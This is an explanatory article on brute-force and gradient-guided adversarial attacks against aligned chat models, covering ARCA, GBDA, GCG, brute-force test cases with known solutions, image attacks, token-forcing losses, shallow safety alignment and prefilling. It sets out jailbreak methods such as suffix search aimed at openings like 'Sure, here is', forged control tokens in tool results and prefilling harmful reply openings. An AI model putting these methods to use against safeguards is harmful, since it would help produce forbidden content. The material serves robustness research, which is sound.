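# Brute-force adversarial attacks on aligned language models, and why natural-language attacks lag behind

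## Aligned chat models, tokens and adversarial inputs

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies train such models further to make chat assistants that follow instructions and refuse requests for things like malware or weapon designs. In the literature on attacks, "aligned model" means little more than a model trained in this way.

The refusals are imperfect. An adversarial input is one chosen to make a model do what its developers trained it not to do. Some are readable, persuasive prompts. Others are strings of word fragments, often meaningless to people, that a computer found by trying candidates. The crudest way to find one is an unguided brute-force search, which tries every candidate or a very large random sample of them. Criminals could use such searches, but researchers run them largely because a model's worst behaviour is hard to measure any other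 way.

### Tokens and probabilities

Before a model receives any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Current vocabularies hold roughly 100,000 to 250,000 tokens, going by the thirteen tokenizers compared in *The African Language Tax* (2026). Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by always taking the likeliest, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

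p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Anyone who can see these probabilities can compute how likely a given reply is, and can watch the number move as the prompt changes.

Vocabulary size also determines how many strings of a given length an attacker would have to search. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion possible two-token strings, which an attacker with a small model and enough time might be able to test. It gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token strings, which is too many for anyone to test.

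The same probabilities give a measure of how odd a text is. The perplexity of a sequence of n tokens, in the form that *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) applies to attack prompts, is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their natural logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08. The average is −1.39, so the perplexity is exp(1.39), or about 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. Three unrelated fragments with probabilities of 1/1,000, 1/10,000 and 1/100,000 have a perplexity of 10,000. For comparison, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) calculate in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over V tokens has an average loss of log V per token, and therefore a perplexity of V on any text.

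Gibberish has high perplexity, so some defences reject prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold. But *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity too.

### The chat template

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly released models, explains the conversion. The application wraps each message in control tokens that mark who is speaking and where the message ends. The format differs between models, even between two chat models built on the same base model. After the last message, the application usually adds tokens that open the assistant's turn. Without them, the model may continue writing the user's message.

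This constrains the attacker. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, write the model's input as

P_pre ‖ X ‖ P_post

where ‖ joins pieces of text end to end. The attacker writes X and nothing else. P_pre holds the earlier conversation and the marker that opens the user's turn, and P_post holds at least the marker that opens the assistant's. So the attacker never controls the last tokens before the reply. Some earlier attacks on language models had assumed exactly that control, which makes the problem much easier and does not match how people use chatbots.

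An attacker can still type characters that look like a control token. The tokenizer, which runs on the provider's server, determines whether the model receives them as the real token or as ordinary fragments. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) planted forged markers in the tool results that AI agents read. Encoding the markers as ordinary fragments, without changing their characters, lowered the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four families of open-weight models. In about half of the tokenizer configurations they examined, the usual software option for doing this misses some of the tokens that enclose tool output. The fixed template is therefore a reasonable assumption for a well-run chat service but a less reliable one for agents.

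### Why alignment training teaches average behaviour

Developers start from a base model trained on a huge body of text and fine-tune it in stages. In instruction tuning, they train it on requests paired with good answers, which makes similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several responses to each prompt and people say which they prefer. A reward model is trained to predict these preferences, and the developers adjust the chat model to increase the predicted reward while keeping it close to the model they started from. Direct preference optimisation instead trains the chat model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Constitutional AI replaces part of the human judgement with a model's own critiques against written principles. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares these methods and cautions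 against treating them as interchangeable.

They do share one feature that matters to an attacker, which is that the quantity they improve is an average. Instruction tuning lowers the average loss over a set of examples. RLHF, in the notation of *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), draws prompts x from a distribution ρ and looks for a model π with a higher expected reward:

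maximise E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from ρ and y from π(· | x)

The attacker cares about the single worst x. Suppose that one string of twenty random tokens makes a model comply with any request. If ρ resembles what people type, that string has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, so even total failure on it changes the expected reward too little to detect during training.

That does not prove the model will fail there, because training can generalise well beyond the prompts it used. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that it probably won't generalise to unfamiliar attacks, because safety training makes existing refusal behaviour more probable without removing the ability to write harmful text. The argument relies on studies of how reinforcement learning affects reasoning, so it is suggestive at most. Developers can also add known jailbreaks to the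 training data, but this shifts ρ only towards attacks that somebody has already found.

Current models refuse plain harmful requests far more reliably than the models of 2023 did. But Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed jailbreaks in the age of AI agents, tested two recent small models against nine attacks, and concluded that strong alignment on plain requests does not imply robustness to adversarial prompts.

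### Adversarial examples, from pixels to text

The idea of a worst-case input to a language model comes from image classification. Researchers have known since about 2013 that tiny changes to a picture can make a neural network mislabel it. A standard version of the problem lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. People barely see such a change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that adversarial changes to a picture can often reduce a classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing or below, even on tasks where it beats humans on ordinary pictures.

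Finding the perturbation is nearly routine. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, which shows how to change the image slightly to increase the loss most. The attacker moves all the pixels a little in that direction, pulls back any that have passed the limit, and repeats. This works because brightness is nearly continuous, so a smaller step still produces a valid image, and a slightly more effective image is usually close to the current one.

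An attacker can't change a token by a small amount. Tokens with consecutive numbers, such as 4,071 and 4,072, may be otherwise unrelated. The network turns each token into a vector, and the attacker can compute a gradient for that vector, but a small step along the gradient generally leads to a point that matches no token. The attacker then has to move to a real token, which may undo the gain. Because some chat models also accept images, Carlini and colleagues could compare image and text attacks directly. They optimised images against several such models and got the chosen toxic output every time, while the text attacks they tried on an aligned model nearly always failed.

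Text does give the attacker more room than images in one respect. An image attack has to keep the original picture recognisable, because a classifier that answers "dog" is correct if the attacker has turned the cat into a dog. A chat model should not explain how to build a bomb whatever the prompt looks like, so the attacker can change the prompt without limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, see this as a problem for the whole field, because results from different attacks and defences are hard to compare without an agreed bound on the attacker. They think progress on average-case failures may be real, but they see very little progress on the worst case.

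### Who attacks, and with what access

Carlini and colleagues describe two kinds of attacker. A malicious user types the adversarial input into the chat to get a forbidden answer, and has no reason to disguise it because no one else reads the chat. A malicious third party uses prompt injection, planting text where a model will find it while working for an honest user. For instance, the text might be in an email that an assistant program has to summarise, and be meant to make the program leak the user's data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this indirect prompt injection to distinguish it from what a user types directly, and attributes it to models receiving data and instructions through a single channel.

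An attacker's options also depend on their access to the model. In the white-box case, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, as anyone can when the developer has published the weights. In the black-box case, the attacker can only send prompts and see the responses. Some services return the probabilities of the output tokens and others return only text. A search that needs a score at every step is far easier with the probabilities. NIST counts both kinds of response as query access, whereas Mia and colleagues use "black-box" only for attackers who cannot see the model's output scores.

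White-box attacks matter even for closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot download. They show the worst a well-equipped attacker could do, and an input found on an open model sometimes works on a closed one, which researchers call transfer. Attackers can exploit knowledge of the defences as well as the weights. An attack designed or tuned around a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

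### Attack success rate

Nearly every experiment in this field reports an attack success rate. The experimenter attacks the model once for each harmful behaviour on a list, then calculates the share of attacks that a judge marks as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of forbidden words or another language model.

The number is easy to misread. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that it usually counts goals achieved rather than attempts that succeeded, so its meaning depends on how many attempts are allowed per goal. If a prompt works one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The figure of 392 comes from an earlier study that reported 89% success on a Llama 2 chat model for its own method, which varied the settings used for sampling replies, and 31% for a gradient-guided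 token search. The study's own method drew 392 responses per request and kept the most promising one, while the token search was given only one response per request.

Judges introduce a separate error. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues construct, two models are equally vulnerable, with α = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. It makes different kinds of mistake on each, however, and the measured rates come out at 46% and 60%. They suspect that gibberish attacks may gain from this, since a confused model can produce rambling text that a judge takes for compliance. A gap of ten or fifteen points between two papers can therefore mean nothing.

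### Brute force, guided search and readable jailbreaks

Brute force needs no knowledge of the model and will find any adversarial input that exists if it tests every candidate, but the sizes given above make this impossible beyond a few tokens. A guided token search uses gradients or scores to decide which token to change next, with the aim of reaching the same inputs in far fewer trials. Papers from 2023 call such methods "NLP attacks", after natural language processing, the field they came from. "Text-optimisation attacks" is a clearer name because their output is often not natural language.

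A natural-language jailbreak is a readable prompt that might cast the model as a character in a story or forbid it to use the usual phrases of refusal. People wrote the early ones by hand, but language models now write many of them, revising each draft based on the target's reply. A token search can also produce fairly readable text if its scoring penalises high perplexity. Both kinds of attack can therefore be automated and readable, but they find their inputs differently. A token search swaps tokens to improve a score, while a natural-language attack composes a message whose meaning gets the model to comply.

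The claim that natural-language attacks "lag behind" combines two claims. The one from 2023 is about the optimisers. Carlini and colleagues showed that text-optimisation attacks missed adversarial inputs that brute force had already proved to exist, so a failed attack of this kind was poor evidence that a model was safe.

The phrase "natural-language attacks lag behind" can also mean that readable jailbreaks are weaker than token search, but that comparison has no single answer. Rando and colleagues took the opposite view in early 2025, writing that human experts still found worse failures than automated search did, partly because role-play and long conversations are hard to reduce to a number that a computer can optimise. Their evidence was a study from 2024, and optimisers have improved since. Access also matters, because a person needs only a chat window to write a jailbreak, while computing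 a gradient requires the model's weights. The 2023 optimisers were too weak to show whether a strong one would beat a patient human.

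## The brute-force test that exposed weak attacks

In their 2023 paper, Carlini and colleagues first tried the text-optimisation attacks of the time, which nearly always failed against an aligned model. Before concluding that the model was robust, they tested the attacks on problems they had already solved by brute force.

The test used toxic language as the harmful behaviour because a program can check for it. A reply counted as toxic if the chosen word or phrase appeared anywhere in it. The models always picked the most likely next token, so the same prompt always produced the same reply.

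### How ARCA and GBDA search

The paper tested two attacks, ARCA and GBDA. Both use gradients, so both need some way of getting from a gradient to real tokens.

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, designed ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent) to find prompts that lead a model to a chosen kind of output. It works on one position in the prompt at a time and leaves the other tokens alone. The obvious method would be to try the whole vocabulary at that position. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so changing a single token this way would take 50,257 runs of the model. ARCA needs far fewer:

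1. It places several random tokens v₁ … vₘ at the position. For each one it computes gⱼ, the gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to the vector at that position.
2. It gives every token v in the vocabulary an estimated score, (1/m) × Σⱼ e_v · gⱼ, where e_v is the vector for v. A single matrix multiplication covers the whole vocabulary.
3. It runs the model on the few tokens with the highest estimates, computes the true log-probability for each, and keeps the best one.
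4. It moves to the next position, and goes on until the model produces the target or the attack reaches its limit on iterations.

The estimate in step 2 assumes that the log-probability changes linearly with the vector. This is roughly true near the point where ARCA computed the gradient, but the vectors of other tokens may be far from it. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, takes one gradient, at the token already in place. Jones and colleagues suspected that averaging gradients taken at random tokens gives a better guide to the whole vocabulary, and averaging did help. They tested the methods on three-token toxic phrases, counting only those that at least one method got GPT-2 to produce. ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%.

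GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack) doesn't choose a single token for each position until the end. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to fool text classifiers, such as programs that sort news stories by topic. GBDA stores a table of numbers Θ, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary, and turns each row into weights that add up to one. The model then receives a weighted average of token vectors at each position. If a row gives 0.6 to one token and 0.4 to another, the model receives 0.6e₁ + 0.4e₂, which doesn't match any token's vector. The numbers in Θ can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works on them.

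An average of many tokens may behave like none of them. GBDA therefore adds random noise gᵢⱼ to each entry and computes the weights as

πᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T)

a formula known as the Gumbel-softmax. When the temperature T is low, nearly all the weight in a row falls on one token. A higher temperature spreads the weight out, which makes the gradients smoother. When the optimisation ends, the attack draws real tokens according to Θ and checks whether they work. It may have to draw several times, because a table that scores well on blended vectors can still yield real strings that fail.

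GBDA worked well against classifiers, its original target. On a news-sorting task, it cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model often used for classification, from about 95% to 2.5%. But making a model produce one particular phrase is a much narrower goal than making a classifier choose any wrong label. In the three-token test where ARCA reached 58%, GBDA reached 4%.

### Thirty tokens against three models

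Carlini and colleagues took harmless conversations from Open Assistant, a public collection of exchanges between a person and an assistant, and cut each one off after a random number of rounds. The attack had to make the model's next message contain a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. It could add thirty tokens, either before or after the user's question. In both cases the chat template added its marker for the assistant's turn after the attacker's text.

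They tried this on three models. GPT-2 had no chatbot training or alignment. The paper describes LLaMA, a model from Meta, as trained to chat but not aligned. Vicuna is a version of LLaMA that its developers fine-tuned to avoid toxic and other harmful replies. The table gives the success rates, with margins of error of one to six percentage points.

| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before the question | GBDA, after the question |
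|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Even with full access to the weights, ARCA succeeded only 6 to 8% of the time on Vicuna, and GBDA 0 to 1%. These low rates don't by themselves show that alignment training works, because ARCA did no better on LLaMA, which had no alignment training. It succeeded there 2% of the time when the attack came before the question. Moving the attacker's tokens after the question raised that figure to 61%, so the distance between those tokens and the reply is a more plausible explanation for the failure on LLaMA.

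The same move barely helped against Vicuna, so its training probably did make it harder for ARCA to succeed when the attack came after the question. The table cannot show whether the training removed most of the adversarial inputs or left them in place and made them harder for ARCA to find.

The 2% is also suspicious because, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out, white-box attacks in earlier robustness research could generally break an undefended model completely, whatever its size. If an attack nearly always fails even without a defense, it is a poor way to test whether a defense works.

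The success rates may also be slightly too high, because the check for toxic words ignored context. The researchers found fewer than ten doubtful cases among the outputs they read. In one, Vicuna swore at the user, then said it was kidding and offered to help.

### Robust models or weak attacks

In slides for a talk on *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini gives two possible reasons for a low attack success rate: "The attack is bad" or "The alignment worked". Running the same attacks on more prompts would not show which is correct, since either would produce a low success rate.

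Jones and colleagues had already encountered a version of this problem. ARCA failed more often than it succeeded on three-token phrases, and they noted that some failures might be inevitable because perhaps no prompt produces the phrase. They therefore also reported success rates over only the phrases that at least one run of any method had produced. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it excludes phrases that every method misses, so a weakness shared by all the methods would not show up.

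To detect such a weakness, the tester needs problems whose solutions are known without relying on the attacks. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, created such problems for image classifiers by planting the solutions. They kept every layer of a defended classifier except the last. They then made many altered copies of one picture and trained a new last layer to separate the slightly altered copies from those altered by the maximum the attacker is allowed. Once the new layer separates them perfectly, every copy in the second group is an adversarial example. Finally, they ran the attack that the defence's inventors had used to evaluate it. If that attack can't find a planted example, its failure on the original classifier is little evidence that the defence works.

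Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. Eleven of thirteen published defence evaluations fell short. In one of the eleven, the attack found a planted example only 4% of the time, which they traced to a bug in the evaluation code. After they fixed the bug and let the attack run for 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found a planted example every time. It also cut the defence's accuracy on adversarial images from the published 60% to 1% or less.

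A failed test does not prove that the defence is broken, though. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a failed test to a mistake in a proof: the theorem may still be true, but the proof no longer gives a reason to believe it. They also warn that a test can be too hard, so that even an attack good enough for the real defence fails it. To judge the difficulty, they run a random attack with about as many tries as the real attack.

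Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, looked for adversarial examples that already existed instead of planting new ones. They couldn't test every picture near a given picture, so they took a slice of the surrounding space with one to six dimensions, laid a grid over it and tested every grid point. The largest grid, with nine steps along each of six dimensions, had 531,441 points. They then ran a standard gradient attack inside the same slice.

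On an undefended classifier, the gradient attack with ten restarts found an adversarial example for every picture where any method had found one. On a classifier defended with k-Winners-Take-All, which makes the outputs jump abruptly as the input changes, the grid search succeeded on 95% of the vulnerable pictures. The gradient attack succeeded on 63% with a single start and 91% with twenty. The adversarial examples still existed, and the defence had mainly made gradients less useful for finding them.

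### Building cases with a known answer

Carlini and colleagues, who shared several authors with both of these papers, adapted the method to language models. Text suits it well in one respect: its inputs are strings from a finite vocabulary, so a computer can list them or draw them at random without first cutting a slice out of a continuous space. They built each case as follows:

1. They took a passage p from Wikipedia.
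2. They put a string s of N tokens in front of it, ran GPT-2 on the combined text s ‖ p and recorded the next token. They did this for every possible string of that length or, where there were too many, for a million random ones.
3. They kept the passage if the next token was almost always the same but occasionally different, and made the rarest token they had seen the target q.
4. They gave the attack the passage, the target and the same number of free tokens. It passed if it found any string at all that made GPT-2 produce q.

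For example, GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" after almost any preceding text. But if the preceding text is "The first name [", the likely continuation is a closing bracket. The closing bracket is therefore a rare output that at least one known text produces, and the attack has to find that text or another that works.

The researchers started from outputs that GPT-2 had already produced, which guaranteed that every case had a solution. If they had instead picked a toxic word first and then looked for a string that produced it, brute force might have found nothing, and they would again not have known whether a solution existed. But starting from existing outputs meant accepting whatever targets turned up, and most of these would be harmless, such as a bracket.

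The test used eight sets of cases, which varied in the length of the target and the number of tokens the attacker controlled (2, 5, 10 or 20). In every set, roughly one string in a million produced the target.

### The arithmetic of one in a million

GPT-2's vocabulary gives about 2.5 billion possible two-token strings (50,257²) and about 10⁹⁴ twenty-token strings. A million random strings make up 0.04% of the two-token strings and a vanishing fraction of the twenty-token ones. It may seem odd that such a small sample would find anything. But what matters is the share of strings that work. If that share is f, the chance that K random draws include at least one solution is

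1 − (1 − f)ᴷ

With f = 10⁻⁶ and K = 10⁶, the chance of success is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. With three million draws, it is about 95%. The formula does not include the string's length. At this prevalence, about 2,500 two-token strings and about 10⁸⁸ twenty-token strings are solutions, and the attack needs to find only one.

The formula also shows that an unsuccessful brute-force search proves little. A million draws would miss a target with a prevalence of one in ten million about 90% of the time, and no feasible search would find one with a prevalence of 10⁻²⁰. So brute force can prove that a solution exists, but it can't rule out solutions longer than a few tokens.

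It also makes the cases' difficulty labels slightly less accurate. A token that turns up once in a million draws may be rarer than one in a million and have appeared by luck, so some cases may be harder than labeled, although each still comes with a string that works.

### Pass rates

Brute force solved 100% of the cases because the set included only cases it had solved. ARCA solved 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%.

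The researchers then made the task easier by allowing the attacks more tokens than the known solution used. With twice as many, ARCA solved 14.6% of cases and GBDA 6.2%. With five times as many, they solved 25.8% and 8.8%. Even with ten times as many, or 200 tokens for a case built with 20, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

Random sampling is a useful baseline here, as it was for Zimmermann and colleagues. If every target had a prevalence of exactly one in a million, about 120,000 random draws per case would match ARCA's 11.1%, and about 30,000 would match GBDA's 3.1%. Whether that makes the attacks efficient depends on how many times they ran the model, and Jones and colleagues designed ARCA to run it sparingly to save time. The pass rates therefore show that ARCA and GBDA, used as their designers intended, missed most of the solutions that existed, but not that gradients are useless. In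 early 2025, Rando and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2023 paper, still described this kind of optimisation as extremely inefficient and close to random search.

ARCA and GBDA mostly succeeded at the tasks they were designed for, and Carlini and colleagues did not call them faulty. The new test cases were harder because the attacker had to control the model's output with a passage they could not edit between their text and the output. Chat templates also put fixed text after the attacker's message, so an attack that doesn't work across fixed text will fail on chat models for reasons unrelated to their alignment.

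### The image attacks

The same paper attacked Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, three open-source chat models that accept pictures. In each, a vision network turns the picture into a series of vectors, which the language model processes together with the vectors of the text tokens. Every step from the pixels to the probabilities of the reply is differentiable, so the standard gradient attack on images still works.

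The researchers started from an image of random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent for up to 500 steps, until the model began its reply with the toxic phrase they had chosen. They put no practical limit on how far the image could change. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on every model, including a version of Mini GPT-4 trained with RLHF.

The attack did not need large changes to the image either. The researchers measured the change as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences between the starting and final images. The average was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the other models. These averages differ by a factor of only three to five, although the paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the rest.

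They also tried open-ended requests. Mini GPT-4 wrote a polite complaint about noise when asked to write a vile letter to a neighbour, but it wrote a stream of abuse when an adversarial image was attached to the same request.

These results are relevant to text because Mini GPT-4 is built on Vicuna, with Vicuna's weights unchanged. Its developers trained only part of the system that converts pictures into vectors. Vicuna's alignment training had limited ARCA to a success rate of at most 8%, but it gave no protection once an attacker could feed the model vectors of almost any value.

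### The conjecture, and what the test could not prove

Carlini and colleagues conjectured from the two sets of results that a better text-optimisation attack might make an aligned model produce harmful output. The image attacks had shown that some input vectors make these models misbehave, and the brute-force cases had shown that existing text attacks missed solutions.

Neither result proves the conjecture, as the paper acknowledges. A picture can place the language model's input at points that match no token. Perhaps only such points produce harmful replies, and every sequence of real tokens is safe.

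The size of the search space makes this hard to believe. If only one string in 10⁵⁰ made a model comply with a harmful request, there would be about 10⁴⁴ such strings of twenty tokens. Brute force would never find one, but a good enough guided search might. However, nobody knew the real share for an aligned model, and it could have been zero.

The brute-force cases also can't show whether an aligned model has adversarial text inputs, no matter how many are solved. The researchers used GPT-2 because a brute-force search on a larger model would have taken too much computation, and their targets were harmless words. They reasoned that GPT-2 is easier to attack than an aligned model, so attacks that fail on GPT-2 are unlikely to succeed on harder models. Their results support this, since both ARCA and GBDA did best on GPT-2. But this reasoning concerns only the strength of the attacks.

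A bigger problem for the test is that its cases may have been too hard. On the same GPT-2, ARCA produced toxic phrases 67 to 84% of the time but solved only 11.1% of the brute-force cases. ARCA had thirty tokens for the toxic phrases and as few as two for some of the cases, and the researchers had deliberately picked passages that left GPT-2 little choice about the next token. Even so, the results show that an attack can fail most of the cases and still do well on the harmful task. Zimmermann and colleagues had warned of this danger, and for related reasons they had kept their modified classifier as close as possible to the original. The 11.1% is therefore not a good estimate of how often ARCA would find a harmful solution on Vicuna if one existed. It does show that ARCA can miss many solutions, so its failure on Vicuna is little evidence that Vicuna has none.

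Other work soon showed that short strings strongly influence larger models too. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts of up to ten tokens to put in front of Wikipedia passages, using three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. At least 97% of the time, they found a prompt that made the model continue with the word that actually came next in the article. When the target was instead one of the 75 tokens the model had originally ranked most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. Some tokens originally ranked among the least likely became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

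The layout matched the brute-force cases, with the attacker's tokens followed by fixed text, and the models were much larger than GPT-2. However, the models had no chat training, and each target was a single harmless token. The experiment made it more plausible that adversarial text existed for larger models, but it did not test refusals.

In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al.) confirmed the conjecture with an attack on an aligned model. Its token search elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna.

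Tests with known solutions remained useful for comparing attacks. Carlini and colleagues had proposed that any new text attack should at least pass their test cases before anyone relied on it to measure robustness. Some later tests guarantee that a solution exists without using brute force. For example, *Claudini* (2026) tests whether attacks can make a model output a random sequence of ten tokens using fifteen tokens of input. This should be possible because the input can tell the model to repeat the sequence.

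## Why attacks aim at the first words of the reply

The attack that succeeded against Vicuna in July 2023 searched for a suffix that would make the reply open with a short agreement, such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. The search targeted only this opening, and the model then wrote the rest itself. Most token-search attacks since then have also targeted the opening rather than a full harmful answer.

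### The true goal and its substitute

What the attacker really wants is a prompt that makes some full harmful answer likely, in any wording. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write this as

minimise over θ: −log Σ p(y | θ), summed over every y in Y

where θ is the attack prompt and Y is the set of all replies that would give the attacker what they asked for. Nobody can compute this sum, because an answer can take an astronomical number of wordings. An attacker could estimate it by sampling replies and judging them, but a search tries a great many prompts. In the standard set-up that Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, started from, it tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 per request. Early in the search nearly all the sampled replies would be refusals, so most candidates would score zero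 and the search would have nothing to follow.

Zou and colleagues rejected the alternative of writing out one harmful answer and making that exact text likely, because many other answers would do just as well and the model may be more likely to produce some of them. A text about one request is also useless for finding a suffix that works on many. The first problem is severe for long answers. If each token of a 300-token answer has a probability of one half, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, even if the model complies every time.

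An attacker who targets a short opening doesn't have to choose the wording of the rest of the reply, because the opening's probability is the total probability of all replies that begin with it. Computing that probability takes one run of the model and no sampling.

But the target opening can be too short. Attacks through images had often needed to force only the first token. With text, Zou and colleagues warn that a search for "Sure" alone might find a suffix instructing the model to forget the request and tell a joke. The model would then be very likely to start with "Sure", but the attacker would only get a joke. They therefore chose a target that restates the request.

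### The token-forcing loss

Let x be the whole input, including the request, the suffix and the chat template, and let t₁ … t_H be the tokens of the target prefix. The token-forcing loss is

L(x) = −log p(t₁ … t_H | x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the target opening has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Their negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69, 0.11 and 0.11, which add up to a loss of 3.21. The model would produce the whole opening about 4% of the time. If a better suffix raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.43 and the opening appears about 65% of the time. The first token accounts for 2.08 of the 2.78 drop in loss, which is typical because refusals and agreements differ from the first token. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search that Zou and colleagues introduced, swaps suffix tokens to lower the loss.

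The formula computes each token's probability as if the model had already produced the earlier target tokens, even if it wouldn't have. Suppose one suffix gives the four target tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, and another gives them 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. The first suffix has the lower loss, 1.23 against 1.58. But if the first suffix also gives the word "I" a probability of 0.6 at the first position, a model that always picks the likeliest token will start with "I cannot", while with the second suffix it will produce the whole target opening.

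Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, correct for this with a large fixed penalty on every target token after the model first departs from the target. The correction made little difference in their tests. Their full attack on Llama 2 succeeded 80% of the time with it and 77% without it.

### Safety training that changes mainly the first tokens

Forcing the opening of a reply works because models often don't stop and refuse in the second sentence. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. On a list of 330 harmful instructions, a chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started the base model's replies with a refusal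 of a few words and let it continue, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. For the base version of Gemma, a family of open models from Google, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

So a base model can already continue a refusal once it has one, and safety training could succeed on ordinary requests by making the opening likely and changing nothing else. To see whether real training had done this, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model at every position of a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

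D = Σ p_chat(v) × log( p_chat(v) / p_base(v) ), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. The chat models had received general chat training as well as safety training, so the measure mixes the effects of both. That makes the small difference at later tokens more telling, because neither kind of training had done much there.

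Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People who write example replies don't write ones that begin helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalised.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds that safety training changes little after the first words of a refusal because the base model already predicts the rest well. With the usual training loss, the gradient with respect to the correct token's raw score is p − 1, where p is that token's current probability. Its size is therefore 0.9 for a token at 0.1, but only 0.01 for a token at 0.99. The paper's proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain. In the two Llama base models Lyu and colleagues measured, the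 probabilities did rise sharply after the first few tokens. But exact tokens in open-ended text seldom get near certainty, and the paper counts about 0.5 as high, so the gradient on later tokens shrinks without vanishing.

They also found that a short harmful phrase inserted partway through a refusal, even after many tokens, could make the rest of the reply harmful, so the opening isn't the only weak point. Attackers who can only write the prompt aim at the start because it is the easiest part of the reply to influence.

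### What a perfect search for the opening would gain

An attacker who runs an open-weight model can skip the search and write the opening words of the reply directly, a method known as prefilling. Prefilling gives the same result as a token search that drives the loss to zero, so it helps show how well targeting the opening words works as a substitute for targeting the full harmful reply.

Prefilling works very well when the text comes from the start of real harmful answers. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they prefilled more tokens. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that 25 such tokens cut refusals from about 100% to below 10% on several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. But these prefills already contain part of an answer, whereas a token-search target usually contains only agreement.

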